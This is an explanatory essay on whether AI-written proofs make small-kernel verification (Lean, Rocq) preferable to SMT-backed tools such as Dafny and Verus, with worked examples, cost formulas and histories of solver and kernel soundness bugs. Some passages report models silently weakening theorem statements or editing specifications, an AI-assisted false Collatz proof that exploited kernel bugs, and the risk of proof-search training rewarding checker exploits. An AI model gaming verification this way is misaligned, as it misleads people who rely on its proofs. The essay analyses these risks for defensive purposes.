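# Whether AI-Written Proofs Make Small-Kernel Software Verification Affordable

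## How SMT-backed verifiers and small-kernel proof assistants check a program

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise statement of what it should do. Some tools rely on a large automatic solver for most of the reasoning and do not check its answer. Others record every step of the proof and check the record with a small program. This leaves less code to trust, but writing the proofs has long taken so much expert labour that few projects could pay for it. Language models now write many of these proofs, so anyone building a pipeline to verify machine-written code has to ask whether there is still a reason to rely on a solver's unchecked answer once proofs are cheap.

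Both kinds of tool start from a *specification*, a formal statement of what a program must do. For a single procedure, it usually consists of a *precondition*, which must hold when a caller invokes the procedure, and a *postcondition*, which must hold when the procedure returns. If the specification is too weak, a wrong program can satisfy it. In an example from the official guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the only postcondition of an absolute-value method is that the result is at least zero. The verifier correctly accepts a body that returns 0 for every input, because 0 meets that postcondition.

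The *trusted base* of a verification is everything that must be free of relevant faults for a "verified" verdict to be reliable. It always includes the specification, because no tool can check whether a formal statement matches what its author intended. The rest of the trusted base depends on the tool.

### One loop in Dafny

Take a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n. The total should be n(n+1)/2, and doubling both sides avoids the division. In Dafny the program looks like this:

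```
method SumTo(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires 0 <= n
  ensures 2 * s == n * (n + 1)
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant 2 * s == i * (i + 1)
  {
    s := s + i + 1;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. The two `invariant` lines are annotations, text that someone adds to the code so that the verifier can finish the proof. A *loop invariant* is a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. Here, twice the running total s equals i(i+1), where i is the counter. Dafny needs the invariant because n has no upper limit, so tracing the loop pass by pass would never cover every case.

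Dafny translates the annotated method into Boogie, an intermediate verification language, and Boogie produces *verification conditions*, logical formulas whose truth implies that the code meets its specification. Boogie works backwards from what must hold at the end. If a formula must hold after the assignment `x := E`, then the same formula with E in place of x must hold before it. No such rule exists for a loop, so Boogie relies on the loop's invariant, using a method described in the University of Washington course notes *Practice*. It checks that the invariant holds on entry. It then discards everything known about the variables that the loop changes, assumes only the invariant, runs the body once from that arbitrary state and checks the invariant again. For the code after the loop, Boogie may assume only that the invariant holds and the loop test has failed.

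For the sum, this yields three conditions:

- On entry, where s and i are both 0: 2·0 = 0·(0+1), and 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n.
- For one pass: if 0 ≤ i < n and 2s = i(i+1), then 2(s+i+1) = (i+1)(i+2), and i+1 is still at most n.
- On exit: if 0 ≤ i ≤ n, i is no longer below n, and 2s = i(i+1), then 2s = n(n+1).

The equation in the middle condition is the invariant with i+1 substituted for i and then s+i+1 for s. The proof by hand takes one line. The left side is 2s + 2(i+1), which equals i(i+1) + 2(i+1) by the assumption, and factoring out (i+1) gives the right side. Dafny also proves that the loop ends, which requires a quantity, such as n − i, that decreases with each pass and cannot decrease forever.

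Dafny handles that algebra automatically by sending the conditions to Z3, an *SMT solver* (short for "satisfiability modulo theories"), which is a program that decides whether any values satisfy a formula over integers, arrays and similar data. Dafny submits the negation of each condition, so for the middle one Z3 looks for integers i, s and n that satisfy the assumptions but break the conclusion. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", no such integers exist and the condition holds. If it returns "satisfiable", it can supply the offending values. *Lecture 25*, a set of course notes comparing Dafny with the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), adds that the solver sometimes runs out of time without an answer, because program verification is undecidable in general. Even the small condition above multiplies i by itself, and no procedure decides every integer formula with products of variables, though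 here the squared terms cancel and the rest is easy.

A condition can fail because the program is wrong or because its annotations are too weak. The University of Washington notes show both cases with a similar loop that adds the numbers below n. With a stray +1 in the body, the one-pass condition failed and the solver produced i = 0, n = 1, s = 0, a state from which the bug does break the invariant. With the body corrected but the equation for s deleted from the invariant, the exit condition failed instead, and the solver produced i = 6, n = 6, s = 16. The program never reaches that state, since the true sum is 15, but the weakened invariant does not exclude it. Whoever writes the annotations, human or model, has to work out which of the two has happened, and the Dafny guide acknowledges that this can be difficult.

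When all the conditions pass, Dafny reports success but, like Verus and F*, produces "no explicit proof object" (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2025, *MINIF2F-DAFNY*). The trusted base therefore includes the translation into the intermediate language, the generator of verification conditions, the encoding for the solver and the solver itself. Parts of that chain can be proved correct. *Formalization of a Realistic Verification-Condition Generator for an Intermediate Verification Language* (Gladshtein and Leino, 2026) proves that if every condition emitted by the generator for B3 is valid, the B3 program meets its specification. B3 is a new intermediate language whose design draws on two decades of experience with Boogie. The translations into B3 and from B3 to the solver remain unverified, and because the proof is written in Dafny, it depends on Z3.

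### The same sum in Lean

A *proof assistant* such as Lean starts from a statement and a proof that someone builds step by step. The usual Lean treatment defines the sum as a recursive function and proves the formula by induction:

```
import Mathlib.Tactic.Ring

def sumTo : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => sumTo n + (n + 1)

theorem two_mul_sumTo (n : Nat) :
    2 * sumTo n = n * (n + 1) := by
  induction n with
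  | zero => rfl
  | succ n ih =>
    rw [sumTo, Nat.mul_add, ih]
    ring
```

The line after `theorem` is the specification. Everything after `by` consists of *tactics*, commands that each carry out one or more proof steps. `induction` splits the goal into a case for 0 and a case for n+1, and in the second case the proof can use the formula for n under the name `ih`. `rw` unfolds the definition, multiplies out and applies `ih`. `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities, then proves the remaining goal, n(n+1) + 2(n+1) = (n+1)(n+2). The algebra is the same as in the Dafny version, and the induction hypothesis serves the same purpose as the loop invariant.

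The tactics themselves are not the proof. As they run they assemble a *proof term*, the complete record of the argument in a much simpler core language. In outline, the term for this theorem is:

```
Nat.rec
  (motive := fun k => 2 * sumTo k = k * (k + 1))
  base   -- a proof of 2 * sumTo 0 = 0 * (0 + 1)
  step   -- for every k, turns a proof for k
         -- into a proof for k + 1
  n
```

Here `Nat.rec` is the induction principle for natural numbers, and `base` and `step` stand for longer terms that replace each use of `rw` and `ring` with a chain of references to definitions and earlier theorems. The full term goes to the *kernel*, the small part of a proof assistant that checks every inference and must accept a proof before it counts as valid. In Lean and Rocq, a theorem's statement is a type and its proof is a term of that type, so the kernel is a type checker. It computes the term's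 type and compares it with the statement. If a bug in `ring` produced a term that proved something slightly different, the comparison would fail.

The Rocq manual calls this separation the de Bruijn criterion, after the mathematician whose 1967 Automath system was the first of this kind. Users can install elaborate third-party tactics, or have a language model generate proofs, without adding either to the trusted base. Independent kernels can also recheck a written-out proof term. According to the Lean reference manual, the official kernel is written in C++, and independent versions exist in Rust and in Lean itself.

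Proof assistants can also use verification conditions instead of an explicit induction, and Lean can handle the loop directly. Lean's tutorial *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen* verifies a `for` loop that sums an array. The user supplies an invariant (the accumulator equals the sum of the elements visited so far), the tactic `mvcgen` generates the entry, one-pass and exit conditions, and the tactic `grind` proves all three. `grind` uses methods from SMT solvers, but it outputs an ordinary proof term for the kernel to check.

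The gap in automation is also narrower than one might expect. Bakšys and colleagues translated a standard set of mathematics problems into Dafny and found that Dafny proved 95 of the 244 test problems without hints, while `grind` alone proved 79 in Lean. The gap is wider on some problems. One, from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to show that 21n+4 and 14n+3 have no common factor. The Dafny proof is an empty pair of braces, while the Lean proof they print beside it, written by an AI prover, is a long chain of explicit rewriting steps. However, the Dafny version takes its definition of the greatest common divisor as an axiom, which adds to what one must trust.

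### Who supplies which part

In both Dafny and Lean, someone writes the specification and the code. In Dafny they also write annotations, and Z3 finds the rest of the argument. In Lean they also write a proof script, which the tactics expand into a term that the kernel checks. The extra work in Lean is mostly writing the script, which language models have made easier.

Models can write every one of these parts. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) lists systems that generate lemmas, loop invariants, other annotations and whole specifications. But a model that may edit anything can make a proof easier by changing the program or the specification. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) lets a model add annotations to a Dafny program and uses a separate check to block any change to the program's logic. The specification needs the same protection. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves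 Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an account of using models to write Rocq proofs, warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem's statement. A kernel can't detect this, because the proof of the weaker theorem is valid.

The definitions that a specification mentions raise the same difficulty. An engineer at the software research company Galois had the coding agent Claude Code formalise a paper on concurrent programs in Lean, and more than half of the resulting code was definitions. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, the engineer highly trusts the theorems Lean checked, but writes that certainty about the whole would take a careful and arduous audit of the definitions. With either kind of tool, a person should therefore settle the specification before the model starts, or at least read it afterwards.

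### Proofs about a model of the code, and foundational proofs

The Lean theorem above concerns `sumTo`, a function written in Lean. If the shipped software is a Rust loop, the theorem is relevant only if something connects the two. One common connection is a translator such as Aeneas, which converts Rust code into Lean functions that engineers then prove theorems about. A June 2026 talk by the Lean team describes the use of Aeneas on SymCrypt, Microsoft's core cryptographic library. The kernel checks every step of such a proof, but the proof does not show that the translated model behaves like the Rust original, so the translator becomes part of the trusted base.

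A *foundational* proof closes this gap by also defining the programming language's semantics inside the proof assistant. The program appears in the theorem as data, in the form of a syntax tree, and a formal relation defines what each command does to memory and variables. The same talk presents a small language with four commands (do nothing, assign, read an input, run one command after another) and a relation called `Exec` with one rule for each. A foundational theorem states that executing a specific syntax tree from any initial memory ends in a state that satisfies the postcondition. For the summing loop, the theorem would contain the `while` statement itself, and the kernel would check every step of the argument from the program text to the result n(n+1).

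Users still have to trust that the formal semantics match the real language or machine. If the semantics describe a high-level language, users also have to trust the compiler, unless someone has verified it. Kraken, a Lean model of the x64 processor, describes machine instructions, so proofs about code at that level don't require trusting the compiler.

Code written in Lean and then compiled is an intermediate case that is easy to overrate. The proof and the program share a language, so no translator from Rust or C is involved. But *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that anyone who extends the theorem to the compiled program's behaviour adds the compiler to the trusted base. According to the Lean manual, the kernel receives a version of each function in which Lean has replaced recursion with more primitive constructs, while the compiler receives the function with its recursion intact. A buyer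 who learns that a proof is "kernel-checked" therefore knows how the tool checked it, but must still ask what the proof is about.

### The six tools

In the table below, small-kernel verification means that a kernel checks the whole proof of a program's correctness, whether or not the proof is foundational.

| Tool | Code it verifies | What the author adds | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
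| Dafny | Its own imperative language, which compiles to C#, Java, Go and others | Annotations | SMT solver (Z3) |
| Verus | A subset of Rust | Annotations | SMT solver (Z3) |
| F* | Its own functional language with effects | Annotations, dependent types, tactics | Type checker together with an SMT solver (Z3) |
| Lean | Lean functions, translated models, or programs in a language defined in Lean | Tactics or proof terms | Kernel |
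| Rocq | The same range, in Rocq | Tactics or proof terms | Kernel |
| Isabelle | The same range, usually in higher-order logic | Structured proofs and tactics | Kernel, which carries out each inference as the proof runs |

F* fits the division least well. It has dependent types (types that can mention values, such as "list of length n") and tactics, so an F* development can look much like a Lean one. Its tactics can simplify or solve a goal, but no small kernel rechecks the finished proof. Lean does have a small kernel, and its manual gives the project's goal as combining the trust that such a kernel provides with the convenience and automation of SMT solvers. Leonardo de Moura, who co-wrote the SMT solver Z3, began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013.

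## Comparing the costs once machines write the proofs

The economic case for choosing a small kernel, now that models write proofs, has four steps:

1. Writing proofs by hand was the main cost of using a proof assistant.
2. Engineers accepted an SMT solver's unchecked answer because it saved much of that labour.
3. Language models can now do the labour instead.
4. A buyer therefore has little reason left to accept a larger trusted base, and the smaller one should decide the choice.

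The first three claims are mostly right, but the conclusion does not follow. Models also write the annotations that Dafny and Verus need, so both routes get cheaper. The choice then depends on the remaining cost difference and on how much the smaller trusted base is worth to the buyer.

### What the seL4 proof cost

The usual evidence that proof labour was expensive is seL4, a microkernel (the minimal core of an operating system) whose developers finished proving its C code correct in Isabelle in 2009. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the commonly quoted figures: 8,700 lines of C, 20 person-years of proof work and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. That is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code.

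The seL4 team's own accounts confirm these totals. But the breakdown by Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, shows that nearly half of the proof effort went into tools that later projects could reuse:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel, including a Haskell prototype | 2.2 |
| General proof frameworks, tools and libraries | 9 |
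| Formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the detailed design meets the abstract specification | 8 |
| Proof that the C code meets the detailed design | 3 |

The proofs specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, and the team expected a similar kernel to need only 6. At 220 working days a year, that would be a little over an hour per line, compared with Kleppmann's figure of half a day. The whole project cost $362 per line of code, and the team estimated that a repeat would cost $127. Both figures include writing the kernel.

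*Proof Statistics*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives about 25 person-years for design, implementation and proof together, while the figures in the table add up to 22.7. A message on the seL4 mailing list recommends the 2014 paper as the authoritative source. The 2009 proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C and left out the boot code, according to *Proof Statistics*.

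Whether this was expensive depends on the comparison. According to microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team, an earlier microkernel with no proof cost a half to a third as much. But Klein and colleagues cite an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software certified to a high security level, and that certification requires less assurance than seL4's proof provides. The blog post attributes the remaining gap with ordinary software mainly to labour, since people had written almost all of the proof by hand. Only half a person-year went into specifications, so the first step of the argument looks sound.

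The seL4 figures are weaker evidence about how much an SMT solver would have saved, because they include no solver-backed proof of the same kernel. In the larger of the two seL4 proofs, 80% of the effort went into establishing invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that every system call must preserve. A solver can do much of the checking that an operation preserves an invariant, but someone still has to come up with the invariant, whether the proof is in Dafny or Isabelle.

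### What the solver saved, and what models now supply

Users of solver-backed tools describe them as a way to save labour. In *Intern talk*, a Microsoft Research talk about Dafny and F*, Woos credits Z3 with relieving programmers of tedious manual proofs. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer's account of learning Lean, describes F* as an attempt to automate away the effort that had kept such languages niche. It also reports that some queries keep the solver running for hours, and that regular users develop a sixth sense for what it will accept. The solver therefore replaced one kind of expert work with a smaller amount of another.

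Besides saving labour, Verus checks Rust code directly, while a Lean proof about a Rust program usually depends on a translator, even when a machine writes the proof. The seL4 group found a way to save labour without relying on an unchecked solver. It built Cogent, a restricted language whose compiler produces C code together with an Isabelle proof that the C matches the source. On two functions of a file system, proof effort was 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4, though the microkerneldude post cautions against reading much into such small pieces of code.

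Recent experience supports the claim that models can write the proofs, at least for small programs. The ImperialViolet post presents a decompressor for the Zstandard format, written in Lean. One of its functions builds a decoding table from a list of symbol probabilities, and the decoder moves from entry to entry as it reads the compressed data. The theorem about this function states, among other things, that for every symbol in use and every entry the decoder might need to reach next, exactly one of that symbol's entries leads there. Several models proved the whole theorem in about 20 minutes, for a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, but they had to change the function's code because its imperative style was harder to reason about.

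*You Can Formally Verify Your Smart Contract Today. Here's How*, by the developer of halmos, a tool that uses SMT solvers to check smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), reaches a similar view. It says the old trade-off between cheap solvers and costly proof assistants has "quietly collapsed". For a simple token, a coding agent wrote about sixty lines of Lean proving that the total supply always equals the sum of all balances. Six months earlier, the same setup had needed a person to help when it got stuck. An SMT solver can need manual hints for this kind of property because the sum covers an unlimited set of accounts. The theorem covers a Lean model of the token, and the author says the deployed bytecode remains unverified.

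The ImperialViolet post warns that proof effort may scale poorly to larger systems. In the seL4 team's experience, effort grows roughly with the square of a system's size. If that also holds for models, ten times as much code would need a hundred times as much proof work, so the cost of verifying a single function would be a poor guide to the cost of verifying a whole system.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation* describes a model-guided search that proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4 itself. The seL4 team had already worked out which theorems to state, including the invariants that took so much of the effort, so this result does not mean that a model could have saved 77.6% of the 11 person-years. Galois, in its account of using Claude Code, likewise says that proving individual theorems is only a small part of the work.

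### What Kleppmann and de Moura argue

Kleppmann's December 2025 essay is about verification in general. He argues that for most software the expected cost of bugs has been lower than the cost of proving their absence, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. Because cheaper proofs change that calculation, he expects formal verification to become mainstream. He acknowledges that a specialist still had to guide the models when he wrote, but extrapolates to full automation within a few years.

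He does not compare the two routes, and he lists F* alongside Rocq, Isabelle, Lean and Agda. He says an invalid proof has almost no chance of getting past the checker, because the checker is a small, verified program. That reasoning does not cover F*, which has no such kernel. His essay therefore supports the claims about labour but does not show that a buyer should prefer a kernel.

De Moura makes the explicit argument for a kernel in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026). He told Gigante in *From SMT Solvers to Lean and the Future of Automated Reasoning* (2026) that he spent seven years on Z3 before he started Lean. He also co-founded the non-profit that develops Lean, so he has a stake in which route people choose.

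His essay, like Kleppmann's, starts from the premise that cost was always the obstacle to verification and that AI removes it. As evidence that this is already happening, he cites a Lean version of the zlib compression library that an AI agent wrote and proved with minimal guidance. He argues that a verification platform for AI-written code needs a kernel of a few thousand lines, small enough to audit completely, so that nobody has to trust the model or a complex solver.

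De Moura also objects that "push-button solvers" return only pass or fail, which gives a model nothing to learn from, and that their proofs often break when the solver changes or someone rewrites a specification in an equivalent form. These objections concern how often a model succeeds and how much repair its proofs need later, rather than the size of the trusted base.

He overstates the objection about feedback. A solver can also return values that break the failed condition, as with the faulty summing loops. Lean does give more detail, since it shows a model the remaining goal and the available hypotheses after each tactic. Benchmarks can measure whether this makes models more successful in Lean.

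De Moura doesn't expect models to make automation redundant either. In *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, he compares using a language model for hundreds of low-level proof steps to using one for long arithmetic. The model can do it, but a dedicated tool is far more efficient. Lean already has such a tool, `grind`, so choosing a kernel doesn't mean giving up solver-like automation.

### A cost formula for comparing the routes

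Even if AI cuts the cost of both approaches, solver-backed tools such as Dafny and Verus may remain cheaper than small-kernel provers such as Lean. A Dafny proof usually leaves less for the model to write than a Lean proof does, and systems such as DafnyPro already use models to write annotations.

A simple formula helps to compare them. It is bookkeeping rather than a finding, because it only adds up the costs that differ between the routes:

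```
cost of one verified procedure = c/p + R + U + q × L
```

- c is the cost of one attempt by the model, and p is the probability that the attempt succeeds.
- R is the cost of rechecking the proof, for example each time a build runs.
- U is the cost of upkeep when the code or the tools change.
- q is the probability that a fault in the checking tools lets a wrong program through, and L is the loss if that happens.

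*Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a framework for comparing language models by price, defines the first term as the expected cost, E, of obtaining one correct answer. The first attempt costs c. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the expected remaining cost is again E. So E = c + (1 − p)E, which gives E = c/p. This assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

The formula leaves out the cost of writing and reviewing the specification. Both routes are assumed to need the same one, so this cost doesn't affect which is cheaper. It may well exceed all the other costs, though, and Kleppmann expects specifications to become the main difficulty once proofs are automatic.

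Suppose that verifying one procedure by hand costs $1,000 in a proof assistant and $100 in an SMT-backed verifier. These numbers and the ones below are invented, and they leave out rechecking and upkeep for now. With a model, each attempt at the kernel-checked proof costs $20 and succeeds 25% of the time, while each attempt at the solver-backed proof costs $5 and succeeds 80% of the time. If the kernel lowers q, the chance of a false verdict, by 1 in 10,000, it is worth its extra cost when the loss L is more than 10,000 times that extra cost.

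| | Kernel | SMT | Gap | Ratio | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $1,000 | $100 | $900 | 10 | $9 million |
| By model | $20/0.25 = $80 | $5/0.8 = $6.25 | $73.75 | 12.8 | $737,500 |

In this example, the model makes the solver-backed route 16 times cheaper and the kernel route 12.5 times cheaper, so the kernel route's cost rises relative to the solver's. But the case for the kernel gets stronger, because its extra cost falls from $900 to $73.75. A buyer who would lose $2 million from a false verdict is better off with the solver when people write the proofs, but with the kernel when the model writes them.

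The cost gap is the right measure only for a buyer who will verify the same code either way. If a fixed budget can't cover all the code, the ratio still matters. At these prices, $10,000 pays for 125 kernel-checked procedures or 1,600 solver-checked ones. If choosing kernel checking leaves the other 1,475 unverified, the ordinary bugs in them may do far more damage than a rare fault in a solver.

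### Tasks that a model never completes

The c/p term can badly understate the cost when p is an average over many tasks. In the invented kernel example, each attempt costs $20 and the average success rate is 25%, so the formula gives $80 per proof. If each of 100 tasks has that success rate, the formula is right, and the whole set costs about $8,000. But the same average could come from 25 tasks that always succeed and 75 that never do. Ten attempts at each of those 75 would cost $15,000 without producing a proof.

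For a task that can never succeed, *Cost-of-Pass* makes the cost infinite, which correctly marks it as infeasible. An average across tasks hides this. In practice a pipeline stops after some number of attempts, k, and passes the task to a person at a cost of H. The expected cost of a task is then:

```
c × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p  +  (1 − p)^k × H
```

The first part is the cost of the model's attempts, and the second is the chance that all k fail multiplied by the cost of a proof by hand. When p is zero, the total is kc + H. With up to ten attempts per task and $1,000 for a proof by hand, the 75 impossible tasks cost $90,000 and the 25 easy ones add $500, for an average of $905 per task. Stopping after one attempt would reduce the average to $770, still almost ten times the $80 given by c/p.

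The tasks a model fails to prove can account for most of the cost, because people must then prove them by hand. These tasks add more to the cost when using a proof assistant, where manual proofs are more expensive. A buyer comparing published success rates needs to know both the average and how many tasks remained unsolved after repeated attempts.

Some tasks fail because the theorem is false, and in that case the agent should give up, since more attempts would waste money. The smart-contract author asked the agent to prove that no user action could lower the price of a token issued by a vault, a contract that holds deposits. After some failed attempts, the agent gave up and returned a sequence of deposits and withdrawals that did lower the price. The author fixed the design by changing the pricing formula, and the agent then proved the theorem in about 150 lines.

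### How upkeep and checker faults change the threshold

Maintaining proofs can restore much of the cost gap that cheap generation removes. A post by the software consultancy Tweag (2026) calls proof maintenance one of the biggest costs of formal proofs, since a small change to a data type can affect many of them. The ImperialViolet post suggests that, with enough automation, engineers may not need to design their proofs so carefully around future changes, because a model can redo the ones that break. But each new proof costs c/p again. If a procedure in the invented example changes nine times and the model rewrites its proof each time, the gap grows tenfold to $737.50 and the break-even loss rises to about $7.4 million.

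That calculation assumes that proofs break equally often on both routes. If solver updates also break Dafny proofs when the code hasn't changed, as de Moura argues, the gap is smaller. Any extra cost per check is also multiplied by the number of times the pipeline runs the check.

The least certain number is q. It differs from the chance that the checker contains a bug, because many bugs never affect a verdict and a wrongly accepted proof does no harm if the program is correct anyway. It also depends on how many attempts the model makes. Suppose each attempt produces a valid proof with probability p and a false acceptance with probability f, and the pipeline retries until the tool accepts something. The share of accepted results that are false is then f/(p + f), which rises as p falls. For a false theorem, p is zero, so any proof the tool accepts is wrong.

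The break-even loss depends heavily on how much the kernel lowers the chance of a false verdict. With the original gap of $73.75, a kernel that lowers it by 1 in 10,000 pays for itself if a failure would cost more than $737,500. If the reduction is 1 in a million, the failure would have to cost more than $73.75 million.

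## What a small kernel removes from the list of things to trust

The reason to pay more for a small kernel is to lower q, the chance that a fault in the checking tools lets a wrong program through. The kernel lowers q by removing other tools from the trusted base, so its value depends on which tools it removes and how often they are wrong.

### The parts of each trusted base

| | Dafny | Verus | F* | Lean and Rocq |
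|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that check the proof | Translation to Boogie, condition generator, Z3 | Encoding of Rust for the solver, Z3, Rust's ownership checker | Type checker, encoding for the solver, Z3 | Kernel, plus the runtime and libraries under it |
| Unproved assumptions | Assumed formulas, axioms, external code | Assumed formulas, axioms, external code | Assumed formulas, axioms, external code | Axioms |
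| Link to the running program | Dafny compiler, then a C#, Java or Go compiler | Rust compiler | Extraction to OCaml or C, then a compiler | A translator and the source language's compiler, or the proof assistant's own compiler or extractor, or a formal model of the processor |

Z3 alone has hundreds of thousands of lines of C++, while de Moura wants a kernel of a few thousand. The kernel also means users don't have to trust Lean's elaborator, which turns what they type into complete terms. Carneiro (2024) explained on the Lean forum that the elaborator is much bigger than the kernel and more likely to have bugs.

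The kernel itself depends on Lean's runtime and on GMP, a library for arithmetic on large integers. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026), Lean now requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer because bugs in earlier versions can cause unsound results in rare cases.

For a buyer with Rust code, the link between the proof and the running program matters as much as the checker. The Verus and Lean routes both rely on the Rust compiler. Both also translate Rust into logic, Verus through its own encoding and the Lean route through Aeneas, and a mistake in either translation would make the proof describe a different program. Moving from Verus to Lean therefore removes Z3 from the list of things to trust but replaces Verus's encoding with Aeneas.

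Code written in Lean normally depends on Lean's compiler, but SampCert, a Lean library that Amazon uses to add privacy-protecting noise to statistics, avoids it. According to the Lean team's June 2026 talk, it uses a custom code extractor instead, which must then be trusted.

### Faults in solvers and solver-backed verifiers

Most bugs in a checking tool can't make it accept a wrong program. A solver crash or timeout delays the user, but the program stays unverified as long as the surrounding tool treats a missing answer as a failure. A bug that lets a tool accept something false is called a *soundness bug*. Because the verifier sends the solver the negation of each condition, the dangerous error is answering "unsatisfiable" when some values satisfy the formula.

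Two research groups searched for such bugs in 2020 by fuzzing, or running a program on large numbers of generated inputs. Mansur and colleagues, in *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*, generated formulas built to be satisfiable and looked for solvers that answered "unsatisfiable". They found 29 previously unknown bugs of this kind in seven mature solvers. Winterer, Zhang and Su, in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, merged pairs of formulas into new ones whose answer they knew in advance. In four months they found 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4 (the predecessor of cvc5), including 29 soundness bugs. With a later method, the same group reached 819 confirmed bugs in a year, though that total includes crashes and other harmless failures.

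These counts are six years old, and the developers fixed most of the bugs. The counts show that mature solvers contained many soundness bugs, but not how likely a verifier's queries were to trigger one. For example, some of the bugs that Winterer and colleagues found were in Z3's reasoning about text strings, which Dafny doesn't use because it encodes strings as general sequences.

The verifier around the solver has faults too. In *Testing Dafny* (2022), Irfan and colleagues generated random annotated programs with known correct verdicts and found 31 bugs across the verifier and Dafny's four compilers. Dafny's developers confirmed all of them. The test programs had no loops and never modified the heap, so they missed much of what makes verification hard. None of these campaigns tested Verus or F* directly, although both depend on Z3.

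### Faults in kernels

Kernels also have soundness bugs. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) puts the rate in Coq, now Rocq, at about one critical bug a year. Lean had a better record for a long time. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) states that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3 during its release history.

That changed in the summer of 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists five confirmed soundness bugs, two of which the developers had already fixed in July, and version 4.34.0 fixed three more in September. That makes eight in under two months, although one was in the runtime and another in Lean's module system. Lean 4's kernel has more features than Lean 3's, which leaves more room for bugs, but much of the increase probably comes from how people now search for them. Patrick Hulin found one of the July bugs with the help of GPT-5.6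 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three September bugs, using the company's internal models.

One of the September bugs shows how subtle these faults can be. The kernel kept a record of pairs of terms it had already found equal by definition. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it also treated A and C as equal, even though its own test might not have confirmed that directly. The result of an equality check could therefore depend on which checks came before it. With a carefully constructed input, someone could use this to prove a contradiction, from which any theorem follows.

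According to the Lean Language Reference, all three September bugs need deliberately constructed input and don't matter to a team that compiles only its own source code. The runtime bug also needs a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. None of the Lean release notes reports that these bugs let a faulty program through. The solver bugs were also found through deliberate testing.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

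On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published the summer's best-known false theorem, a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, both accepted the disproof.

Lean's developers trace this to two unrelated bugs in a postmortem that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The official kernel failed to check one part of certain data type definitions. Nanoda checked that part but failed to verify a name in a different kind of expression. The proof used an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted and put it in the part that the official kernel didn't check. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after they received a minimal example, and nanoda's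 bug had already been fixed.

The developers concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed a separate bug in each program. But users need current versions of both. Kumar thinks the timing of the two discoveries was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug.

### What agreement between kernels shows

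The chance that two kernels both accept a false proof is the chance that the first accepts it, multiplied by the chance that the second accepts it given that the first has. If the kernels fail independently, both numbers are small. In practice, their failures can be related, and the second number may not be small if the kernels have a common ancestry or someone has tuned the proof against both.

The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, is "not really an independent implementation", because its author derived it from the official C++ code. Lean4lean had the same bug that Kumar's proof exploited in the official kernel. Nanoda has separate code, but it also accepted a false proof based on one of the September bugs, which lean4lean is believed not to share. A buyer therefore gets more from a second kernel with different origins, but neither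 nanoda nor lean4lean would have caught every bug.

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs many proof checkers on the same proofs. In the round that includes Lean 4.35.0, it lists 36 checkers, written in languages from Rust to COBOL, and tests them on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean each reject all 97, while nine other checkers accept at least one. Some of the 36 are variants of one another, so they are not all independent.

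A perfect score shows that a kernel avoids the errors its testers have thought of. *Lean4Lean* points out that soundness bugs are rare and tend to be in places developers never thought to test. A proof of the kernel's correctness would give stronger evidence. The Lean4Lean project is working towards one for Lean, and Kumar's company uses Candle, a checker that he and others have already verified.

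A kernel also makes it easier to find out which proofs relied on a bug in the checker. A proof term is a fixed object, so a buyer can run every stored proof through the corrected kernel and see which ones fail. A Dafny user can rerun the verifier with a newer solver, but a failure may only mean that the new solver couldn't find a proof in time.

### Why a model that searches for proofs changes the risk

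A person who writes proofs in good faith will probably never trigger a fault that needs 18 GB of memory and an unusual data type, but a model that makes many attempts might, especially if its training rewards it for getting proofs accepted.

Suppose one in a million attempts to prove a false theorem triggers a fault that makes the checker accept it. Someone who makes ten attempts a day would need about 270 years to make a million. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a model of that name, which writes Lean proofs about programs, against models allowed 128 attempts per theorem. With that many attempts per theorem, a pipeline that tried to prove 10,000 false theorems would make 1.28 million attempts and produce about one false acceptance on average.

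Training can further raise the odds that the checker accepts a false proof. Li and colleagues feed the model's own successful proofs back into its training data. This is a sensible way to teach it, but if the checker accepted a false proof, the model could learn to produce more like it.

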